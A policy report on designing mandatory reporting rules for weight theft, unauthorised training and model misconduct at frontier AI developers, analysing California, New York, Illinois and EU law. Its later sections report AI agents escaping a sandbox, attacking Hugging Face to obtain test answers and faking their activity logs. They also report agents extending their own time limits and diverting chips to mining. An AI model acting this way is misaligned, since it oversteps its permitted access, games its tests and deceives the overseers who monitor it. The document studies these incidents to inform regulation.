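# Mandatory Reporting of Security Breaches at AI Developers: Designing the Rules and Counting What They Miss

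## What AI incident reporting is and which rules apply

AI incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority that something has gone wrong with an AI system or at the company that develops it. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have had to report incidents for decades, but such duties are new for developers of the most capable AI models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveyed the world's rules in July 2025 and found mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. The Chinese duty to notify the government concerned illegal content. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers to report certain incidents, including some thefts of model weights.

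### Model weights, and why a stolen copy matters

A language model is stored as files of numbers called model weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them, using vast amounts of text and computation, until the model gives useful output. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run or alter the model.

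Model weights cost far more to produce than to copy. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few companies can afford. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one consumer hard drive. Exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems meant to hold it, can therefore give a thief the product of the training run without the cost of training.

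When a model's weights are stolen, the larger loss for public safety is the developer's control over how the model is used. Most leading developers keep their best models' weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw a model altogether. They can do none of this with a stolen copy, and the thief can train it a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights, so the concern about theft applies only to models whose weights are kept private. New York's legislature addressed some of these models. Large developers must publish an account of how they protect the weights of models they have not yet released, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

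### What a report lets a government do

After a theft of this sort, the original is still in place and the service keeps running, so customers notice nothing. The developer may be the only party other than the thieves that knows. A government that receives no report has to rely on its intelligence services, a press leak or an announcement by the company.

A government that receives a breach report can start an investigation while the logs still exist. It can warn other developers that use the same software or cloud provider, watch for signs that somebody is using a stolen copy of a model, and compare the breach with the security measures the developer had publicly promised. Other uses take longer. Wei and Heim mention preventing repeats of past harms, identifying unfamiliar risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers. Over some years, the reports also provide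 an incomplete count of breaches.

All of this supposes somebody competent at the receiving end, and a reporting law does not by itself supply that person.

### Reporting, sharing and response

The point about competence comes from *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief dated 12 May from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's members at the time were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

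Suppose an intruder copies a developer's weights. The developer's security staff, perhaps with outside forensic consultants, begin incident response, which means containing the damage in real time. They cut off the intruder's access, work out what left the network and rebuild the compromised machines. Incident reporting comes after the event, when the developer's lawyers notify the state because the event meets legal criteria. It runs in one direction, from company to authority. A week later, the security team engages in information sharing by describing the intruder's method to its counterparts at other developers, so that they can fix the same weakness. Such sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust, since a company that fears a fine or a lawsuit will keep its findings to itself.

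Based on this distinction, the Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an information-sharing forum can trigger a reporting duty. It also warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond. Slides for a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held two days later set out the same three-way division, so the federal agency most likely to standardise these terms has at least encountered them.

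The Forum's proposed line between mandatory and voluntary reporting is more contentious. It wants legal triggers to be narrow and precise, and it would leave near misses, meaning events that could have caused a reportable incident but did not, to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that companies interpret vague definitions differently, so their reports can't be compared. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to do the reporting, but the argument is still reasonable.

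The Forum's sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, has so far operated among its member companies, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments. A near miss shared only under that agreement therefore reaches no public authority. A government that accepts the case for a narrow trigger for mandatory reporting also needs its own voluntary channel.

### The parts of a reporting rule

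Any reporting rule has six parts. The trigger is the set of facts that creates the duty to report. The reporter is whoever bears that duty, and the recipient is the authority that receives the report. The clock is the time allowed, counted from a moment the rule names. The content is what the report must contain. The use is what the recipient may or must do with the report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A frontier developer is, in essence, anyone who trains or begins to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Developers ordinarily have 72 hours to report. According to the National Law Review's guide to the Act, the department accepts amended reports as more information arrives, so the first report can be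 less complete. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Wei and Heim cut the subject another way. They reviewed reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and arrived at seven dimensions along which a system can vary:

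- Policy goal: safety learning, or accountability for harm. This governs the use.
- Actors submitting and receiving reports: users, victims, companies, employees, third parties or governments. These are the reporter and the recipient.
- Type of incident: safety, rights or security. This is half of the trigger.
- Level of risk materialisation: a hazard (a flaw in the system), a situation (a flaw exposed to the outside world), a near miss or a harm event. This is the other half of the trigger.
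- Enforcement: voluntary or mandatory.
- Anonymity of reporters: open, confidential or anonymous.
- Post-reporting actions: information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action. This is the use again, seen from the recipient's desk.

Enforcement and anonymity describe the terms on which the reporter deals with the recipient, so they don't belong to any single part. Wei and Heim have no dimension for the reporting deadline or the report's content because they set out to study institutions and left out operational detail.

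Wei and Heim also excluded incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, a more important exclusion for the theft of weights. Their dimensions still fit these incidents reasonably well, since "security" is one of the listed types and cybersecurity is one of the nine industries. The scale of risk materialisation fits less well because they define an incident by its effects: it either caused harm or could have but ultimately did not. A stolen copy that nobody has yet misused has harmed no one, but calling the theft a near miss suggests that the danger has passed, even though the thief still has the file.

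Wei and Heim's most useful finding for a drafter is that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, though possible in theory. The two goals require conflicting designs, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest building separate systems, for instance a voluntary one for learning, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's programmes, and another, open to reports from citizens, that can lead to audits.

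### The rules by legal status

The state laws have much in common. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version on 27 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the final version borrowed California's size thresholds and some of its key definitions but kept a much shorter deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Illinois law has similar requirements and adds independent safety audits. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, dates the first of those audits to 2028. He also mentions Connecticut's narrower law, which covers internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection.

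The relevant European rule is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Wei and Heim instead cite Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems and requires reports to national authorities. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, but a provider that signs it can use it to show that it complies with Article 55.

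At federal level in the United States there is guidance and no reporting law written for frontier models. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* sets out the reporting stage: companies should first meet whatever legal duties they have, then share further details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI.)

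| Rule | Force | Position at the start of December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding | In force since January 2026 | Tam |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Final text signed; registration portal open | Infobae |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from the start of 2027 | Passed; audits begin in 2028 | The Paypers; Tam |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Text of the Act |
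| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Open to providers as a way to show compliance | Text of the Act |
| US federal incident practices | Voluntary | Published 16 October 2026 | The Vanguard USA |

The American rows resemble the division of labour that Wei and Heim recommend. The states run compulsory systems with penalties, and the federal agencies offer a voluntary channel for learning that accepts near misses. However, the federal channel is poorly suited to stolen weights because it is for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant action that nobody instructed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. A human hacker's failed attempt on a developer's weights is therefore not the kind of near miss the channel was built for. The same article, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green,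 predicts that the voluntary practices will become the standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, so they may not remain voluntary in practice for long.

Several of these rules could change in 2027, and California's are the most likely to expand. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside companies, Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies how to extend the list of reportable incidents to such losses of control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They are proposals for legislation, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026), so the duty in SB 53 has not changed. New York's law has not changed since March, but the portal opened on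 10 November, and a week later the Attorney General announced a unit for enforcing AI law.

Congress could also narrow what the states may do. The White House and the Federal Trade Commission spent the year trying to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that they used an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would be a statute if enacted. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since called for a version that sets a federal minimum and keeps more protective state laws in force. Anyone drafting a state rule now has to allow for either outcome.

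### The order of the choices

A drafter could take the six parts in any order, but most orders lead to rework, because each part limits the next.

The drafter first has to decide whether the reports are for learning or for enforcement, because whether reporting should be compulsory and whether a regulator should see the reporter's name both depend on that choice. The next step is to set the trigger, which defines the events that must be reported. California set its trigger too high. When the agents escaped in the summer of 2026, state law already specified who had to report, to whom and by when, but the governor still had to ask for proposals to extend the duty to such events.

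After deciding which events must be reported, the drafter can choose the reporter by asking who is in a position to know about them, and the recipient by asking which authority could do something useful with the report. The deadline depends on how soon the reporter could know about an event and how soon the recipient would need to. The deadline in turn limits what the report can contain, since a company cannot report what it has not yet found out. The Forum argues that deadlines set as if the investigation were already finished produce premature and unreliable reports.

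The last step is to estimate how many reports the finished rule would produce and check whether the recipient has enough staff to read and act on them. If it does not, the drafter has to find more staff or narrow the trigger.

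## Deciding when stolen or exposed model weights must be reported

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to define a reportable incident at a frontier developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Theft or tampering: someone without authorisation gains access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results.
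- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. This means a risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
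- Loss of control: a frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. If a model tricked its developer and copied out its own weights, the clause would probably apply the day it happened. Theft of the same files by a person would fall under the theft clause, which applies only once someone has been harmed.

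### The theft clause, phrase by phrase

The Act does not define "unauthorized". The natural reading is that the developer decides who may do what with its weights. On that reading, an employee who is allowed to read the files at work but takes them home has authorised access but has still committed an unauthorised exfiltration.

The clause then lists access, modification and exfiltration. Access is the mildest and could be as little as opening a directory. Modification covers an intruder who alters the model in place without taking anything, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour. Exfiltration, which the Act also leaves undefined, is the actual theft.

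The weights must be "the model weights of a frontier model". The Act defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter that training adjusts, which matters when a thief gets only part of a model. A copy taken halfway through a training run may come from a model that has not yet crossed the 10^26 threshold, even though starting the run already made the company a frontier developer.

The last condition is harm, expressed in the words "that results in death or bodily injury". A lawyer could argue that those words apply only to exfiltration, so that access and modification would be reportable even without harm. The legislative record weighs against that reading, because the committee that reviewed the change described it as limiting whole categories of incident to those that result in harm. The condition is also odd because the injury need not be serious, so a broken wrist would satisfy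 it, but the theft of a model worth billions of dollars would not if nobody was hurt.

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and sells them, and the developer confirms the theft the next morning. SB 53 does not require a report, because nobody has been hurt. If the buyer then uses the model to run a ransomware campaign that costs businesses $900 million, the developer still has no duty to report, because the damage is below $1 billion and nobody has been injured. If the campaign also shuts down a hospital and a patient dies, the developer must report, provided it learns of the death and can connect it to the stolen copy.

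The Act's other provisions do not fill the gap. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone, so the 24-hour rule covers only the danger of further injuries. The Act encourages voluntary reports about models below the frontier threshold, but not about harmless thefts of frontier models. Anyone using the Act's reporting form, which is also open to the public, must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

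New York's final text has the same condition. The clause on the New York State Senate's legislation site matches California's almost word for word, and a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reproduces it. In New York, the duty to report begins once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which for stolen weights must include a reasonable belief that someone was hurt as a result.

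Illinois's SB 315 also has four kinds of critical safety incident, but similar laws can differ by a few words, which here are enough to decide whether a theft is reportable. A developer should read the Illinois clause before assuming that the harm condition applies there.

### Wordings that count the theft itself

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had no such condition. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" by any of four means. One was the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of a model's weights.

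New York's legislature used nearly the same list when it first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an event involving weights counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that the definition could cover events that had not yet led to harm.

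These two wordings are broader than SB 53's, but they don't make every theft reportable. The developer initially judges whether the theft raised the risk of a catastrophe. Theft of a leading model's complete weights would nearly always raise that risk, but theft of an old or weak model's weights might well not.

SB 53 itself had the simplest wording for part of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the theft clause as it then stood. The clause covered the same three acts but set no condition, so any unauthorised access to a covered model's weights would have been reportable.

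Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On its own, this is another harm condition, though looser than California's because the incident may lead to the outcome "directly or indirectly". The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter goes further by setting a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights.

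A provider that has signed the Code would therefore struggle to argue that a theft of its weights fell outside the duty, but one that has not signed could argue that nothing listed in the Act's definition has happened yet. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that argument. Drafters elsewhere can avoid this uncertainty by listing weight theft in the binding text.

### How the harm condition entered

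An Assembly floor amendment on 5 September 2025 limited the reporting of intrusions to those that caused injury or death, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The change came with little explanation, eight days before the legislature's final vote on the bill, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates to 13 September.

The floor amendments were substantial, so the bill went back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September. In its second analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee attributes a long list of changes to a wish "to address opposition concerns". One change limits certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others lower the maximum penalty, raise the revenue threshold for large developers and remove independent audits. The analysis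 gives no separate reason for the harm condition.

Other passages of the September analysis did not reflect the change. The statement that reporting should allow people to find and reduce potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes" appears unchanged in both versions, as does the remark that California's and New York's bills define critical incidents similarly. That remark was fair in July, but by September New York's bill covered a theft that merely raised the risk of disaster and California's did not.

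In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, went through the main amendments without mentioning the harm condition, and no legislator asked about it. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last round of changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics also took part. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits and why, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

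Industry's published objections partly explain this. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature to "eliminate vague triggers" and to allow more time for investigation. It also argued that a developer could not feasibly report incidents involving versions of its model that other companies had modified and were running themselves. That objection is sensible for downstream incidents, but it has little bearing on a theft from the developer's own servers, and a narrower change could have addressed it. New York's signing agreement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe in its report the limits of its own knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified its model.

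New York adopted the condition, which California's legislature had added in a hurried amendment, as part of a larger compromise. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise replaced much of the original act with language similar to California's and kept several New York provisions, but not the broader clause on weights.

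### Whether to wait for harm

The official record contains almost no argument for the harm condition, but a good one is that it reduces false alarms. Under the July wording, a mistaken permission setting that let an engineer open the weights directory for an hour would have been a critical safety incident. Such mistakes could be frequent at a large developer, which has many employees, several cloud providers and constantly changing access permissions. Each would need an investigation and a legal review, and an office with a small staff would have to read the resulting report. The Frontier Model Forum worries that trivial reports would bury serious ones, and it is probably right about incidents of access.

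A harm condition also spares the developer a hard prediction, since whether somebody was injured is a matter of fact. Deciding whether a theft "demonstrably" raised the risk of a catastrophe requires a judgement about the future, and a company that judges wrongly may pay a penalty. Two companies with the same breach could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, similarly complained that the July bill's definition of catastrophic risk could expose companies to liability for "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

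There is also a security argument for requiring fewer reports. Breach reports describe how people got into AI companies, so foreign intelligence services would like to read them, and fewer reports would leave less to protect. The Chamber of Commerce coalition raised the same concern about the summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

However, if a theft becomes reportable only after an injury, the report comes too late to prevent that injury. SB 53's findings describe timely reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says incident reports are meant to let governments intervene before events become catastrophes. Between the theft and the injury, the thief can train away the model's safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure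 AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, pointed out to the San Francisco Public Press. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the newspaper that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag" in itself.

A less obvious objection is that the Act makes the duty to report depend on the consequences of a theft. A developer may know nothing about these, even if it knows everything about the theft itself, because it cannot monitor a stolen copy. This also undermines the claim that the test is clear. An injury may be easy to verify, but showing that it resulted from a particular stolen copy could take a criminal investigation, and the police would have little reason to look for a stolen model if nobody had told them about one.

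The condition will also limit what the state can learn from its own figures. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A year with no reported thefts of weights could still have had any number of actual thefts, as long as no developer had linked one to an injury.

Most of the case for the harm condition is an argument against reporting every unauthorised access, and it is much weaker for exfiltration. Permission settings are often wrong, but the complete weights of a frontier model should rarely leave a company by accident, and when they do, the event is specific enough to describe in a short report. A drafter could therefore treat the three acts differently. Exfiltration would by itself require a report once the developer reasonably believes that a copy has left, though how it can establish this is a separate problem.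 Access and modification would require one only with some further sign of danger, such as evidence of a hostile intruder or an altered model in use. This would address the concern about false alarms without delaying reports until someone is harmed.

### Six test cases

The cases below show how the wordings differ. Two of them happened, and the rest are types of event that a drafter should expect.

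In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a quantised version of an older Mistral model, meaning a copy with the weights rounded to save space. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

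Both models were far below the present size thresholds. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each unit of training text, the largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 1/180 of the 10^26 threshold. The table therefore assumes that every model involved is large enough for the rule to apply, that its developer wants to keep the weights private, and that nobody has been hurt.

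| Event | SB 53 and RAISE as enacted | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 1047 | RAISE as first passed | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | No | Yes | If it raised the risk | If it raised the risk | Probably |
| Mistral leak, 2024 | No | Probably | If it raised the risk | If it raised the risk | Probably |
| Contractor sends prompts to an unreleased model | No | Probably not | Only if used for critical harm | If it raised the risk | If the breach was serious |
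| Theft of part of the weights | No | Probably | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | Depends on the part |
| Theft of encrypted weights without the key | No | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Distillation | No | No | Only if used for critical harm | Possibly | Probably not |

One column contains only noes because we assume that nobody has been hurt. The other entries depend on details that a drafter can settle in advance.

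Both historical leaks began with people outside the developer who had permission to hold the weights, so a trigger that covers only intrusions into the developer's own network would miss them. "Inadvertent release" and "misappropriation", terms used in both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, fit such events better than "exfiltration" does. A definition should also include altered copies. The leaked Mistral weights had been rounded, which changed the numbers, so someone could argue that the file did not contain the weights Mistral had trained. It is also doubtful that the Mistral leak would have met the "increased risk" test. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published, so the leak may have added little to what anyone could download.

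If the contractor opens the weight files, that is unauthorised access to weights under every wording that counts access. If the contractor only types questions into an internal tool, they use the model without seeing its weights, which never leave the server. That use may still be worth reporting if the model is unreleased and lacks finished safeguards. The first RAISE Act could have covered it, since it listed unauthorised use of a frontier model separately. SB 1047 covered unauthorised use only where it caused or materially enabled critical harm.

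California defines "model weight" in the singular, which suggests that a partial theft of any size must be reported. That is too strict. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models by sending them queries, and a single layer cannot run as a model. A fixed percentage would also be a poor test, since a thief can take a large file in pieces over several weeks. It would be better to require a report when enough has been lost to run the model or rebuild it cheaply, counting related thefts together.

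California's data-breach statute generally requires notice about encrypted personal data only if the intruder is also believed to have obtained the key. The same rule would suit model weights, but it should also require a report if the key leaks after the theft, because a stolen encrypted file remains a threat for as long as somebody might find the key.

Distillation is the hardest case because nothing is taken in the ordinary sense. Someone sends a model many questions and uses its answers to train a second model, which acquires some of the first one's abilities. Developers have complained publicly about this far more than about stolen weights. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges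 with its Claude models. Both claims come from the companies making the complaints.

The recent cases are mostly borderline ones for a theft clause. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The secrets concerned chips and the software that runs them, so a clause about weights would not cover them, however valuable they were. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether a theft clause covers that case depends on how the rule treats a model's own actions.

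One reason to include distillation in a reporting rule is that whoever makes the copy ends up with a capable model that the original developer cannot monitor or withdraw. But distillation has no obvious moment of breach. Each request looks like ordinary use, a campaign may run for months, and it is usually unauthorised because it breaks the developer's terms of service, which the developer can rewrite. If developers had to report each suspected case, their own contracts would determine what the law covers. Developers could instead report periodically on the number and scale of the campaigns they have detected, which would give a government most of the information it could use.

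## Deciding when unauthorised training and a model's own actions must be reported

A developer can lose control of a model that never leaves its servers. Somebody may retrain it without approval, or the model may do something nobody asked for while running as an agent, which means carrying out a series of actions on its own. SB 53 does little to address either case. Its theft clause covers the "modification" of weights, and two other clauses concern loss of control and deception, but the Act does not mention unauthorised training, meaning training that the developer did not approve or that the law forbids.

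### Four kinds of unauthorised training

An insider or intruder can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. They can also use the developer's computers to train a different model, or sabotage a training run. An AI agent can start or change a run without instruction. These events threaten different things, so a single reporting clause would suit some of them poorly.

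Suppose an engineer secretly fine-tunes a frontier model so that it will help people make nerve agents. The engineer has modified the weights, as AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines them, so the developer must report it if an injury results. But a lawyer could argue that the engineer modified nothing, because fine-tuning usually saves its result to a new file and leaves the original unchanged. In a popular method called low-rank adaptation, the engineer trains only a small set of extra numbers, which are used alongside the unchanged original weights. A drafter can cover both cases by including the creation of an altered version of a model, whatever the technique.

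A clause about weights would still miss changes made by other means. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which are text given to the model before each conversation and are separate from its weights.

A drafter also cannot rely on the amount of computation to identify dangerous fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes six operations per parameter for each unit of text, so training a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million units takes 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the 10^26 threshold. One server with eight modern chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could do that in about five hours.

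If someone uses the developer's chips to train a different model, no frontier model's weights change and SB 53 does not apply. The danger to the public depends on what the person trains, and they could usually have rented chips elsewhere, so this kind of incident is the weakest candidate for a special AI rule. The best reason to report it to a government is that an intruder who can start jobs on a developer's cluster may also be able to reach the weights.

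Sabotage has at least one well-known precedent. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. ByteDance called rumours of tens of millions of dollars in damage exaggerated, said that its commercial products and large models were unaffected, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan. Sabotage may only waste a training run, which is a commercial loss, or it may leave a hidden fault in a model that the developer then releases, which endangers the public. The developer may not know at first which has happened. A sensible rule would therefore require a report when the developer cannot rule out that the sabotage affected a model in use or close to release.

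Published reports so far show agents interfering with training only in small ways. In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI described an automated research system that tried to edit the code to extend the time limit when its experiments overran. Researchers at Alibaba later reported that an agent in training had diverted some of its chips to mining cryptocurrency. SB 53's clause on weights does not specify who must have changed them, so it would apply to an agent that retrained a model, but again only after an injury. It is harder to decide whether the agent had permission, since a developer may have told it to run whatever experiments seem useful. If the developer records who approved each training run, a run without a recorded approver is unauthorised, and nobody has to interpret the agent's instructions.

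### Whether other rules name it

New York's and Illinois's laws add nothing to California's on this point. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that all three define a critical safety incident identically. The vetoed SB 1047 came closer by covering the critical failure of controls, including those that limit who can modify a model, as long as the failure demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The first version of the RAISE Act borrowed that language. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are told to protect against sabotage by insiders and by their own models, but the Code's reporting measure covers serious cybersecurity breaches and has no category for training.

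Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so if its definition of an incident left out unauthorised training, a state might be unable to require developers to report it.

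A proposed treaty addresses unauthorised training most directly. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing anyone's motives. The nerve-agent fine-tuning would still fall far below the lower threshold.

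| Event | SB 53, RAISE and Illinois | SB 1047 | EU Code | US federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider fine-tunes a model | Only after an injury | If it raised the risk | If the breach was serious | No, because a person did it |
| Someone trains another model on the developer's computers | No | Probably not | If the breach was serious | No, because a person did it |
| Someone sabotages a training run | Only if weights changed and an injury followed | If it raised the risk | If the breach was serious | No, because a person did it |
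| An agent starts or changes training | After an injury, or if it dangerously deceived its developer | If it raised the risk | Unclear | Yes, if significant |

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The last row is still mostly hypothetical for training, but agents have taken other actions on a large scale without being told to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could attack computer systems. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a software flaw to get out, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to get the test answers.

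About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders reached five customer datasets over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were behind it and published a fuller report on 26 August.

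### Was the breach reportable?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force that July. As far as the published accounts show, the agents did not touch the weights of a frontier model, so the theft clause was irrelevant. The loss-of-control clause requires a death or bodily injury, so it did not apply even though OpenAI had plainly lost control, because nobody was hurt. The damage was far below the threshold of the catastrophic-harm clause. That left the deception clause, which Arnold and Llerena went through element by element in the days after OpenAI's announcement.

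A model must first use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it debatable whether the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and nothing public at that point showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported after an investigation permitted by OpenAI that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That seems a clear case of subverting monitoring.

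The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed the agents' evaluation to elicit hacking within a sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company, so they considered this element arguably met as well. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", but the statute's exemption is much narrower. A drafter could remove the doubt by ending the exemption once the behaviour affects anything outside the test environment.

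Arnold and Llerena found the last requirement, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, the most difficult. The financial damage was limited, and a great deal more would have to happen for a breach to kill fifty people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. Autonomous hacking ability does increase the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models.

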